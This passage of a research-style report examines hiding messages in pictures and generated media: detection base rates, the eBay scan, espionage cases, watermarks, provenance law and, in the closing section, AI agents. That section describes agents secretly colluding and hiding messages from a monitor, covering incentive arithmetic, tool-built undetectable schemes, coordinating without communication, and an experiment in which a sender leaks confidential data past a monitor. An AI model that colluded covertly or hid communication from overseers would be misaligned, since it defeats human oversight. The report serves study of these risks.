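| One forum, after a tip | 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1 in 12 |
| Ten suspects | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10 in 11 |
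| Ten wrong suspects | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 | None |

The detector is equally good in every row. In the third, the observer has already found the sender through whatever led to those ten people, such as an informant or an unexplained payment. The last row shows the result of a bad tip, and an investigator who trusted the third row might take its ten flags for proof.

Investigators can also narrow the search without a tip by counting flags per account. Suppose the 100 million pictures belong to a million people with 100 each, and all 100 stego files come from one of them. About 63% of the innocent users would have at least one flagged picture by chance, so treating a single flag as grounds for suspicion would catch most of the population. If false alarms are random, an innocent account has less than one chance in several million of reaching ten flags, while the guilty account would have about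 90.

Cover-source mismatch, though, concentrates false alarms on certain accounts. If one user in a thousand has unfamiliar software that sets off the detector on most pictures, 1,000 innocent accounts would have dozens of flags each, with one guilty account among them. If the 100 messages came from 100 different people, counting flags per account would hardly help, since each sender would have about two flags instead of one.

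Steinebach and colleagues also favor pooled steganalysis, but they expect most of a sender's stream of pictures to be innocent decoys. They propose using two detectors. The first should pick out suspicious streams while raising few false alarms. The second then searches those streams for stego files and should miss few of them. One candidate for the first detector wrongly flagged 1.3% of covers and missed 37.8% of stego files. They report that their approach could identify most streams that used F5, an embedding method from 2001, after examining ten stego files from each. They did not test it on generated pictures.

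### Two million pictures from eBay

The base-rate problem had already appeared in practice. In February 2001 *USA Today* reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on the web, and *Wired News* named eBay and Amazon as places where they did so. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, noted that none of the articles offered evidence, and went to look. (*USA Today* later found that the author of its story, Jack Kelley, had invented parts of several others.)

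The two researchers, then at the University of Michigan, wrote a program that downloaded more than two million JPEG pictures from eBay auctions. A second program, Stegdetect, checked them for traces of three hiding tools then publicly available: JSteg, JPHide and OutGuess. All three tools overwrote the least significant bits of the values that make up a JPEG file. In an ordinary picture, some of these values occur much more often than neighboring ones. An encrypted message contains about as many ones as zeros, so hiding it in those bits makes neighboring values occur about equally often. Stegdetect measured how close to equal they had become.

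Provos and Honeyman's detector flagged about 17,000 pictures, 15,000 of them for JPHide. They then tried to open the JPHide pictures by guessing passwords from a dictionary, using about 60 computers around the university that together tried 200,000 words a second. To test the system, they included some pictures of their own with known passwords, and those were the only ones it opened.

The researchers concluded that there was probably no significant use of steganography on the internet. A follow-up described in LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* covered a million pictures from the discussion network Usenet. Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 of them. The dictionary had grown to 1.8 million words and phrases. By 2003 the researchers had still not found a hidden message in either collection.

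The scan of eBay pictures could have missed hidden messages. Stegdetect missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide files in a laboratory test, and a dictionary attack opens only files with weak passwords. Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were weak. If JPHide's users were no more careful, the scan had a 10% to 21% chance of finding each hidden message. At 10%, the eBay collection could have held 28 such messages and the scan would still have had a 5% chance of finding none. On that assumption, at most perhaps one eBay picture in 70,000 held a JPHide message, but people who go to the trouble of hiding messages may also choose better passwords.

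The result gives much weaker limits for other methods. A newer version of OutGuess already evaded the test, and password guessing failed against every version of OutGuess because too many wrong passwords looked right. The result also doesn't carry over to generative steganography, which does not overwrite anything.

Stegdetect raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a single digital camera. It flagged nearly 1% of the pictures on eBay, and Provos and Honeyman assumed most of these flags were wrong. This was cover-source mismatch on a large scale, because web pictures were often lower quality than the calibration photographs. Drawings and plain backgrounds also caused false alarms.

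Wayner (2002), in *Maybe no stego on eBay afterall*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces an estimate by Chet Hosmer, a co-founder of the detection-software company WetStone. Hosmer estimated that one eBay picture in 100,000 looked suspicious and one in 15 to 20 million really held a message. A participant in the discussion complained that he had not produced any examples. But even if he was right, his estimate does not conflict with the earlier result, because at that rate a collection of two million pictures would most likely contain no message. Using his rate in the example above, instead of one in a million, would leave about one correct flag in 170,000 to 220,000.

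### Spies, thieves and malware

People have hidden messages in pictures. Steinebach and colleagues mention a Russian spy network in the United States, ten of whose members the FBI arrested in June 2010. The court papers describe a special program the spies used to hide text in pictures on public websites. Agents discovered this through a secret search of a home, not through steganalysis. They copied some computer disks there and photographed a slip of paper with a 27-character password on it.

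Steinebach and colleagues write that Osama bin Laden and others in al-Qaeda used steganography, but Provos and Honeyman could find no support for stories of this kind in 2001. A better-documented case dates from 2011, when German police arrested a man in Berlin who was carrying a memory card. They eventually found more than 100 al-Qaeda documents hidden in a pornographic video on the card. He was moving the file by hand, so someone monitoring internet traffic would not have seen it.

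For a company, the most relevant case is that of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer who in 2018 hid turbine files in a picture of a sunset and emailed it to himself. The email would hardly have stood out among everything else that left the company that day. General Electric caught him because it had earlier noticed encrypted files on his work computer and had installed software to record what he did there. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiring to commit economic espionage.

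All three cases came to light through a search or through monitoring of the suspect's own machine. Such searches may work well, but the same pattern would appear if hidden messages usually went unnoticed. Cases become public when somebody makes a mistake, so they are a poor guide to how many people hide messages without being caught.

Malware gives a fuller record, because security companies collect samples of it. Duqu, a spying program discovered in 2011, attached stolen data to small JPEG pictures before sending it out. In 2014 researchers found a version of the banking malware Zeus that fetched its instructions from a picture. These programs often just add data to the end of a picture file, which a simple check of the file's structure reveals. Malware writers want to get past a filter that lets pictures through, which is much easier than making the hidden data statistically undetectable.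 They also cannot keep the method secret for long, because an infected computer has to be able to read the hidden data, so an analyst who obtains the malware usually obtains the procedure and the key as well.

People who evade censorship mostly disguise their connections rather than hide data in pictures, although researchers proposed delivering censored news in shared photographs as early as 2010, in a system called Collage. Snowflake, a tool from the anonymity network Tor, makes a connection resemble a video call, and a user can browse ordinary websites through it. Hiding data in pictures is far slower, and might work for a news bulletin but not for browsing.

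None of these cases involved generated media, and there is no publicly known case of people using it to pass hidden messages at scale. The technique is recent, and ordinary detectors would probably miss a competent user. Still, hiding data in photographs was free and easy in 2001 and few people appear to have done it, which gives some reason to doubt that many people now hide messages in generated media.

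### Why not use an encrypted messenger?

One explanation is that most people with something private to say have an easier option. Signal and WhatsApp are free, and they automatically set up keys, encrypt messages end to end and correct transmission errors. They can also send in a second what would take thousands of pictures to hide. Two people who can exchange a secret key for steganography could just as well agree to install one of these apps.

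The usual reply is that a messaging app hides what people say but not that they are talking. A network operator can often see that a phone is connected to the service, and the service may learn who contacts whom. That would be enough to endanger the soldier in Anderson and Petitcolas's example. Some governments also block these apps. China, for example, blocks both.

The reply is right about the soldier, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to. Billions of people use WhatsApp, so in most countries an encrypted conversation is ordinary and nobody draws a conclusion from it. Like encryption, hiding messages in pictures often reveals that two people are in contact. If an employee privately sends a journalist 20 pictures of lighthouses, an observer learns that they are in contact even if the scheme has perfect security.

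Posting the pictures in public avoids this. Anyone can look at a popular gallery, so the receiver is one viewer among thousands, and the receiver never has to reply. The Russian network used public websites in this way. Generated media has an advantage here because an account that posts new artwork every day needs no other explanation where many others do the same.

The software needed to hide messages is still a risk. Unlike a messaging app on a phone, a program for hiding messages in pictures requires an explanation if someone finds it, and the people who would benefit most from secrecy are also the most likely to have their computers searched.

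## How do watermarks and provenance labels affect hidden messages?

Hidden data in a picture may just be the generator's watermark. Several large AI companies place invisible watermarks in the pictures their systems make. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Google had counted more than 180 billion marked images and videos by October 2026, up from just over 100 billion in May. An observer looking for covert messages in synthetic media therefore has to search among files whose hidden data is innocent.

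### One technique, two purposes

A program can embed a watermark or a covert message in the same way, by replacing some of the random choices behind a file with choices that look random but mean something to a key holder. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) presents one mathematical tool for both jobs, the *pseudorandom code*. Like an ordinary error-correcting code, it adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can read it despite damage, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. The result is a watermark if the program always encodes the same message, meaning "this file has a mark", and steganography if the sender can encode any message.

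A watermark may need to carry less data than a covert message. One bit is enough to show whether a particular company's system made the file, though a longer watermark might add the model's name or the date. A covert sender usually wants to fit in as much data as possible, and the image schemes described earlier carry between 261 and 2,048 bytes per picture.

Covert messaging and watermarking also differ in who can use the key. A covert sender shares a key only with the receiver. A company keeps its watermark key to itself or lets others use it through a detection service, and it can make the whole arrangement public. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), who developed Google's watermark, write in *SynthID-Image* that, unlike in steganography, they may not care whether the public knows about the marks.

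Some watermark designers want marks that nobody else can detect, mainly to protect quality. If no feasible test can distinguish marked files from unmarked ones, no feasible measure of quality can show that the mark made them worse. Christ and Gunn consider undetectability essential for steganography but are less sure that watermarks need it.

### What an undetectable watermark guarantees

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, gave the standard definition. An observer may send any prompts it likes to the original model. It may also send prompts to a second model, which is either another copy of the original or the watermarked version, and has to guess which. The watermark is undetectable if, for every observer with limited computing time,

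| Pr(it answers "marked" when the second model is watermarked) − Pr(it answers "marked" when the second model is a copy) | is negligible

"Negligible" means that, as the key length λ grows, the difference shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or 1 over any higher power of λ. This definition is close to the security game of Hopper and colleagues. Christ and colleagues note that applying Hopper's definition to watermarks would give their own.

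They proved that any language model can have such a watermark if one-way functions exist. Text written without the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector. The detector almost never misses a marked response if generating it involved enough randomness, measured in bits of entropy. For a response of length *L*, the required entropy grows in proportion to λ × √*L*, so a response four times as long needs about twice as much.

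Watermarks and covert messages both require some unpredictability in the model's output, because an answer that is certain in advance has no room for either. A covert sender can choose a prompt with many possible answers, but a watermark has to stay undetectable even when a hostile user asks for something with only one possible answer.

Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, extended the idea to diffusion models by using a pseudorandom code to choose the latent vector. They proved that if the code looks random to every efficient observer, so do the latent vectors, and no such observer can distinguish the finished pictures from unmarked ones. They also proved that any picture made independently of the key has no greater chance of counting as marked than a maximum false-alarm rate the operator sets in advance.

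Gunn and colleagues' guarantee covers many pictures together, which some earlier guarantees didn't. Gaussian Shading, another watermark from 2024, came with a proof of "lossless performance", but the proof applied only to a single picture. A company that marks thousands of pictures with the same key makes the same mistake as someone who reuses a key in a covert scheme. The pictures all come from one region of the latent space and resemble each other too much, and Gunn and colleagues could see the lack of variety by eye.

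To test whether their watermark could be detected, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. On new pictures, it detected their watermark no better than guessing, but it detected every other watermark they tested perfectly. They could reliably store 512 bits (64 bytes) in a picture, or about 2,500 bits (312 bytes) if nobody tried to remove the mark. The larger amount is slightly more than Bauer and colleagues' covert scheme carries, so the size of a payload doesn't always show whether it is a watermark or a covert message.

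Gunn and colleagues warn against relying on their scheme where undetectability is critical. Their theorem describes what happens as the latent vector gets longer, but Stable Diffusion's latent vector has a fixed length of 16,384. The settings in their experiments also did not meet the proof's conditions.

### How the guarantees have held up

Later work has strengthened the theory behind these watermarks but reduced confidence in their practical versions. The original proof of robustness covered damage chosen without looking at marked files, but a real adversary may study many of them before choosing what to damage. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) proved that a slightly modified code withstands this as well. A detector can still recognize the mark after an adversary changes almost half of the code's bits, and a receiver can still read a one-bit message after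 changes to almost a quarter of them.

Nobody can do much better than these fractions. Changing half the bits can make the string completely random. Strings that encode two different messages typically differ in about half of their bits, so a string midway between them differs from each in about a quarter of its bits, and the receiver cannot tell which was the original.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* how much computation it takes to defeat the only practical version of these codes. In one example, an outsider could detect the watermark almost every time with 2²² operations, about four million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Cryptographers usually want an attack to need about 2¹²⁸ operations. For the image watermark of Gunn and colleagues, detecting the watermark took fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations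 and defeating its robustness took fewer than 2⁶⁰.

These results do not contradict the theorems, which guarantee security only when the code is long enough. For text, Wang and colleagues estimate that the usual standard of security would need a code of more than 16 million symbols, about 500 times the longest output they assumed a language model could produce. They mainly analyze versions in which anyone may have the key for adding marks, and an observer without that key may find it harder to detect the marks. They propose repairs and think image watermarks could still be practical with somewhat weaker undetectability.

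*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* and *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) both rely on the difficulty of "learning parity with noise", the problem of recovering a secret from many simple sums when some of the answers are wrong. Researchers believe this problem is hard, but Alrabiah and colleagues point out that every known pseudorandom code has attacks much faster than trying all the keys. A covert message in such a code would have the same weakness as a watermark.

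### The marks that companies use

Google's SynthID, the most widely documented watermark in use, is simpler. One neural network adds the mark after the generator has finished the picture, and another detects it. This lets Google use the system with any generator, but the mark cannot be undetectable in the strict sense because, as Gunn and colleagues observe, anyone who has the unmarked picture can tell the two versions apart. Gowal and colleagues aim for a mark that people cannot see and that ordinary editing doesn't erase. SynthID can also carry a payload of several bits alongside the basic signal.

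In October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public website for checking files. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the website recognizes marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Apple will follow. The website is, by its own description, "not a general AI detector". If it finds no mark, the file may still come from another company's model, or heavy editing may have weakened the signal.

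The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Its signed records describe where a file came from, which tools made it and how people edited it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google is extending these records to photographs from the camera app on its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones, to certify that AI did not generate the images.

However, a C2PA record is easy to lose. Gowal and colleagues write that people often strip metadata by accident. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues add in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) that platforms may drop it when they re-encode an upload. A watermark in the pixels is meant to survive such handling, so some companies use both.

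### The identifier in Microsoft Paint

In August 2026 a software developer found that Microsoft Paint and Photos, two programs that come with Windows, hide an identifier in AI-generated pictures. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, describes taking apart the programs to see how this works. When a user asks for a picture, the program sends the prompt to a Microsoft server, which checks it and returns a 16-byte identifier. The user's own computer then generates the picture, and the program hides the identifier in the pixels. If Paint can't hide the identifier, it shows an error instead of the picture.

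Users can turn off the small Copilot logo that Paint adds to a picture, but the invisible mark remains. Microsoft's documentation mentions watermarking but doesn't explain it in detail, according to a press report that nicolaasjan reposted in *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*. Many people who share these pictures probably don't know they are passing on 16 bytes of hidden data.

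Hidden data in a generated picture does not prove covert communication. Suppose a company's security team extracts 16 random-looking bytes from a picture that an employee sent out. The bytes could be an encrypted message or part of an encryption key, but they may also be a watermark that Paint added when the employee generated a picture for a birthday invitation.

Marks could also make the observer's statistical tests less reliable. Gunn and colleagues trained a network to recognize conventional watermarks, and it learned to recognize every one they gave it, so those marks leave detectable traces. A steganalysis detector trained for a different purpose might miss these traces. But a detector trained on unmarked covers might also flag marked pictures as suspicious, much as detectors fail on photographs from an unfamiliar camera. An observer can reduce this risk by including marked pictures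 among the training covers.

A detector that could find all hidden data would flag nearly every picture from a service that watermarks its output. The observer would then need the provider to confirm which of the hidden data was its own. An undetectable watermark would cause no extra false alarms, because it would look like the generator's ordinary randomness to anyone without the key.

### Sorting synthetic files from photographs

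A mark is good evidence that a file is synthetic, or at least edited with AI. In Google's own tests, the partner version of SynthID detected 99.72% of marked pictures under the worst alterations tested, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%. Rijo notes that the SynthID figures do not apply to the public website.

Setting aside marked pictures could make hidden messages easier to find. In the previous section's example of a forum with 100,000 pictures, about one in 12 flagged pictures contained a hidden message. Suppose 45,000 of the pictures come from services that mark their output, and the sender uses an open model that doesn't. If the observer sets aside every marked picture, about 55,000 remain. False alarms fall from 999 to about 550, and about one in seven flagged pictures contains a hidden message.

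Signed photographs could narrow the search further. If the observer could also set aside 25,000 pictures with intact camera records, about 30,000 would remain and nearly one flag in four would be right. A valid C2PA signature shows that nobody has changed the picture since it was signed, which rules out the classical kind of hiding after that point, but the file may already have contained hidden data when the software signed it.

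The assumption about the sender is reasonable for schemes with security proofs, because those schemes don't work with commercial services. But a sender could also hide data in a finished picture from a service that marks its output, and an observer who ignored every marked picture would miss that message.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence of a picture's origin than a mark is. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it with software that adds no mark. An unmarked picture may also be an ordinary photograph, or come from a company that doesn't use the marking scheme. Marks therefore identify many innocent synthetic pictures, but not the ones a careful covert sender is most likely to make.

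Google's public website is also unsuitable for monitoring a network. Rijo reports that the site's terms forbid bulk checks by software and that it keeps a fingerprint of each uploaded file for 24 hours. An organisation that wanted to scan its own traffic would need an arrangement with Google. Google says people check about a million files a day through its services, a tiny fraction of the number of pictures OpenAI's users alone generate. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to check much of the web for marks eventually, and designed their detector for high volume.

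### Can a mark and a payload share a picture?

One picture can carry two hidden signals if the designers plan for it. *Dual-Guard* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts one mark in the starting noise of a diffusion model and another in the compressed picture that the model produces before expanding it to full size. Both carry the same 64-bit fingerprint. The mark in the noise shows which system made the picture, and the other helps locate later edits.

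On a benchmark of 2,400 samples, the system wrongly rejected 0.3% of unaltered pictures as coming from somewhere else and wrongly reported tampering in 0.1%. It accepted a picture only if it correctly read at least 99.5% of the 64 bits in the noise, which in practice means all of them. The watermark in the noise therefore nearly always survived the addition of the other watermark without error.

This suggests that two marks can coexist, but it is limited evidence about covert messages. Xie and colleagues tuned the two marks to work together, and each holds only 8 bytes. A sender might want to add a few hundred bytes to someone else's marked picture, where the existing mark was not tuned to work with the hidden message.

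The effect of a watermark probably depends on whether it is added before or after the hidden message. If a company adds SynthID to a picture that already contains a payload in its latent vector, the watermark acts as extra noise, because the receiver has to recover the vector from slightly altered pixels. This may do less damage than JPEG compression, which people can sometimes see, but a few wrong bits were enough to lose a whole message in Bauer and colleagues' tests.

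If the sender instead alters a finished picture that already has a mark, the mark will probably survive, because designers make these marks to withstand much larger changes than a classical hiding program normally causes. The watermark in *InvisMark*, for example, holds 256 bits, and its detector reads more than 97% of them correctly after various kinds of editing. A picture with a valid mark may therefore still contain a hidden message.

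If the company's watermark and the hidden message both use the latent vector, the random choices that the watermark fixes can't carry any of the message. With an open model, a sender can leave out the watermark to free those choices.

### Does damaging the payload also damage the mark?

Processing that destroys a large payload often leaves a watermark in place, because the watermark can repeat a small amount of information many times. Gunn and colleagues show this within a single scheme, where the detector, which only has to decide whether a mark is present, is more robust than the program that reads a message from it. A 512-bit message survived almost as well as the mark itself, but they report the 2,500-bit capacity only for unattacked pictures.

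The watermarking team's detector still found 94% of the marks after JPEG compression at quality 20, which visibly blurred the pictures. Compression at the much gentler quality of 50 destroyed most of Bauer and colleagues' covert messages, which were hidden in pictures of the same size. The two teams used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but a gap like this is expected when the watermark has to deliver a single bit and the covert message more than 2,000.

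A platform could therefore choose a level of processing that destroys most large payloads but keeps most watermarks. This would limit the size of hidden messages, which matters most against large thefts of data, but it wouldn't stop short instructions. A covert message as short as the 16-byte Paint identifier could specify a time and a place. It could also have as much redundancy as a watermark, and would then survive about as well.

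A picture's C2PA provenance record is stored in its metadata, so saving the picture again without changing a pixel can remove the record but leaves a message hidden in the pixels intact. A platform that strips metadata to guard against hidden data therefore loses the provenance record without removing any message in the pixels.

### Tracing a file to an account

An identifier could help an investigator find out who made a picture. Paint's 16-byte identifier can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, enough to give every picture its own. If Microsoft kept a list of which account received each value, it could find the account behind any picture whose mark it could still read.

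Press reports disagree about whether Microsoft's identifier is meant to trace images to users. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* calls it a tracking tag for each image and each user. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* describes it as merely a way to verify that AI was involved. Reverse engineering a program can show what the program receives and hides, but not what the server keeps. The design makes tracing possible, but that doesn't show that Microsoft does it.

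Guan and colleagues propose such tracing openly. Their system hides a signed identifier in every generated picture. A separate classifier examines each picture together with its caption, because an innocent picture can become a threat when somebody adds the right words. Investigators decode the identifier only if the combination looks harmful. But the classifier would not notice a hidden message, so a picture of a lighthouse with the caption "Lovely evening" would not trigger a check even if it contained one.

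Tracing would therefore help mostly after something else had raised suspicion. An investigator with 20 suspicious pictures from several accounts might learn that one person generated all of them, which could connect accounts that seemed unrelated. Tracing would work even if nobody could read the hidden message.

Tracing a picture's watermark leads to whoever generated the picture, who may not be the person who hid the message, since someone else could have downloaded and altered it. Xie and colleagues also cite research in which outsiders made new pictures that carried another party's mark, so a mark alone is a poor basis for an accusation. Tracing also fails when people run open-source tools on their own computers, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge about providers' logs. If a competent sender uses an open model, there may be no provider records to check.

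### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied are exempt. The duty began to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect shortly before, the Digital Omnibus, gave generators already on the market more time. The political agreement of May 2026 set their deadline at December 2, though the date in the published regulation may differ.

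The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover Article 50, so a company that supplies a complete open-source image generator still has to build in a mark. But this duty does not apply to a private person who runs the software at home, and it has no practical effect on the copies of older models that people already have.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. The state legislature moved the law's starting date from January 1, 2026 to August 2, 2026. Providers must offer a free detection tool and place a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. As far as feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link.

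Office Watch argues that Microsoft's identifier goes beyond what European law requires. That seems right, since a mark that only shows a picture is artificial would satisfy the wording of Article 50. But California law requires a unique identifier, so large providers now have a legal reason to hide one in their pictures. The California law does not require the identifier to point to a user, and it forbids the public detection tool from revealing data that could identify a user.

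Neither law obliges providers or platforms to search files for covert messages. A provider that marks a picture correctly has met its duty even if the picture also contains a stolen password. Starting January 1, 2027, California will require large online platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users, but only if the data follows a recognized standard. From that date, sites that offer models for download must not knowingly offer generators that lack the required disclosures, which may make unmarked open models somewhat harder to find. Large platforms also must not knowingly strip standard provenance data from uploads, so a platform that re-encodes pictures to destroy possible hidden messages would have to preserve that data as far as technically feasible.

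## Can AI agents communicate through the media they generate?

The senders discussed so far are people who run a hiding program. An AI *agent*, a language model that can use tools and work on a task over many steps, could also send hidden messages, perhaps to another agent. This would require one model that can hide a message, another that can read it, and a reason for both to do so without being asked. Researchers have shown that current models can hide and read short messages in pictures on request. There is much less evidence about what models do unasked, and nearly all of it concerns text.

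### The theory of secret collusion

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) puts AI agents in the place of Simmons's prisoners. Several agents, each with its own objective, exchange messages over shared channels while a monitor reads them. A weak monitor sees only the messages, but a stronger one can also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate how the agent would respond. Agents collude if they coordinate in ways the system's designer did not intend, and they collude secretly if they hide this coordination in messages that look innocent.

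Motwani and colleagues use a short calculation to show why agents might do this. They divide an agent's score into a part *g* for its main goal, such as the value of an investment portfolio, and a part *h* for side conditions, such as not committing fraud. They assume that collusion helps with the goal whether or not it is secret, and that only open collusion brings a penalty:

*g*(secret) = *g*(open) > *g*(honest)

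*h*(secret) = *h*(honest) > *h*(open)

The total, *g* + *h*, is then highest for secret collusion. Suppose honest trading scores 100, collusion adds 10, and getting caught subtracts 20. Open collusion then scores 90 and secret collusion 110. Training that rewards a badly specified objective could lead agents to collude secretly even if they have no wish to deceive anyone.

The second line assumes that the monitor never catches secret collusion. If it catches a share *q* of cases, secret collusion scores 110 − 20*q* on average, which is worse than honest trading once *q* exceeds one half. A mediocre monitor would therefore remove the incentive to collude in this example, but not if the gain from colluding were larger than the penalty.

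In 2024, models' limited skill at hiding messages still offered some protection. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 was clearly better at it than the other models they tested, but its ability was still limited. A perfectly secure scheme would have required a model to simulate its own output probabilities, store a long random key and compute something close to a minimum-entropy coupling. But the ability to hide messages rose with general capability, and it rose faster than equally capable monitors' ability to catch them. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models hid information in ordinary text without being given a code, and a 2025 study by Mathew and colleagues in which collusion emerged without any retraining.

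### Fifty drawings

In October 2026, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide each of 50 short messages in a drawing, without telling it how (*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*). Fable writes each drawing as SVG code rather than using a diffusion model. SVG is a text format that lists each shape with its position, size and color, and ordinary software turns the code into a picture.

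Fable mostly used features that anyone can see. In 33 of the 50 drawings, the heights of similar objects stood for letters, and 23 of those 33 showed a city skyline at night. Other drawings used the tilt or color of objects. In one drawing, 40 stars above a mountain lake spell out a 40-character sentence. Each star stands for one of 26 letters or a space, so it carries log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. The picture therefore holds about 190 bits, or 24 bytes, which is less than a tenth of what Bauer and colleagues' scheme hides. But the researchers had models read the messages from screenshots, so these messages would probably survive the kind of compression that destroyed Pulsar's.

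Dellinger (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* that a new Fable session recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. Both were told to look for a message and could run programs, but they had only the finished pictures, without the code behind them or any description of the method. Astra's lead is too small to show that it is the better reader. Even if Astra solved every picture that Fable solved and five more, two equally good readers would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16.

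Fable and its readers shared no secret key, as Loupia (2026) also points out in *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, so anyone who suspects a message can try to read it. An investigator who gets an English sentence out of 40 stars can be sure that it is no accident, whereas a suspicion about a well-designed scheme with a key may never be confirmed or ruled out. All 50 pictures held a message, so the results give no false-alarm rate, but most false alarms about such messages would be easy to dismiss.

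Someone with no reason to be suspicious might still miss these messages. Dellinger mentions a user of the social network X who needed leading prompts to get Fable or Astra to notice the message in the stars. This is one person's experience with one picture. Needing a prompt is a small obstacle for an observer, who can tell a model to look, but a bigger one for a receiving agent, because nobody will tell it which pictures contain a message.

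### Who controls the random choices?

Fable's drawings lack the protection that the proofs offer. The stars sit at evenly spaced levels, one for each letter, and an observer who measured many drawings could search for this pattern. The observer would also need ordinary drawings by the same model for comparison, because a model that writes coordinates as code may often use round numbers even when it isn't hiding a message.

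A provably secure scheme would leave no such pattern, but it requires the sender to control the generator's random choices, such as the latent vector in which Bauer and colleagues hide messages. A language model that calls an image service can decide what the picture shows, but it normally can't control which random numbers the service draws.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and separate software then uses those probabilities to pick a word at random. The model therefore doesn't control the randomness in its own text, which is why Motwani and colleagues list "self-sampling" among the abilities a model would need for a provably secure scheme.

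An agent that can run its own software can operate a generator itself instead of asking for its output. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that current coding agents with realistic tools can build working versions of provably secure text schemes. The difficulty of these schemes still held models back in 2024, but it is no longer a dependable safeguard.

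Rippin and colleagues' result depends on what the monitor can see. They assume that it reads everything the agent sends but not what the agent does with its tools, and that the agent already shares a key with the receiver. They defend the first assumption by pointing out that few developers watch tool use closely, but developers could start doing so. They tested only text. To do the same with pictures, an agent would probably have to run an open image model, which requires several gigabytes of files and a lot of computing time, both hard to overlook in a log.

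### Agreeing without a conversation

Even if two agents can each build a scheme for hiding messages, they still have to choose the same one. If they can't discuss it openly, each has to guess what the other will choose, like two people who have arranged to meet in a city without naming a place. Both may go to the main railway station because it is the obvious choice. Economists call such a choice a *Schelling point*, and copies of one model might be unusually good at finding them because they learned what is obvious from the same training.

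Rippin and colleagues measure this with a *coordination index*, the probability that two agents drawn from a sample have made the same choice. If *m* of *n* agents choose a particular option, that option contributes

*m*(*m* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

and the index is the sum over all options. Applied to the drawings of Kezin and colleagues, the formula gives (33 × 32) / (50 × 49), or about 43%, for the use of height alone. Two separate Fable sessions would thus both encode letters as heights more than two times in five, without any contact.

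Most schemes require sender and receiver to agree on every detail, not just the general idea. If two agents agree on the method 43% of the time and on each of five further settings half the time, they agree on everything only 1.3% of the time. In tests by Rippin and colleagues, agents often converged on the same family of schemes but seldom on all the details at the first attempt. The researchers expect more success where agents share files, interact repeatedly or can search for a common solution.

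Agreeing on a secret key without communicating is harder still. Two copies of a public model might choose the same key because it is the obvious choice, but an observer can then find it by prompting a third copy. The more reliably copies choose the same key, the more easily an observer can find it this way.

Dineen and colleagues tested more directly whether agents can agree on a code before any contact. They asked separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather. Of the 24 possible orders, the copies favored the same one, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When a sender followed that order, a receiver that had never played the game got every value right. When the researchers assigned the sentences to conflict with that order, the receiver got every value wrong at first and needed about eight rounds of feedback to correct itself.

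This shows that copies can understand each other without prior agreement, but a person would probably have chosen the same order. The result was weaker for compass directions. Copies agreed completely on these when the researchers asked them separately, but their accuracy was well below perfect when the game began.

Shared training isn't needed to explain how models read the drawings either. If Fable had relied on a private understanding between copies of itself, a new Fable session should have read the pictures better than Astra, a competitor's model, but Astra did at least as well. Shared training may explain why Fable so often draws skylines, but reading them looks more like ordinary puzzle-solving, which an observer's model can also do.

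### What agents do when nobody asks

A model that hides a message on request shows that it can hide one and is willing to when instructed. The request supplies the motive, the message and the idea of hiding it. The results of Kezin and colleagues therefore provide almost no evidence of how often Fable would hide messages unprompted.

The main experiment of Dineen and colleagues addresses this question more directly. A sending agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but was told to keep this confidential. It wrote summaries of a public report for a receiving agent, which had to choose a connection to block. A monitor checked every summary before delivery. Both agents scored a point whenever the receiver blocked the right connection, so the scoring rewarded the sender for leaking the confidential information. Each pair started without a shared code and learned after each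 round whether it had succeeded.

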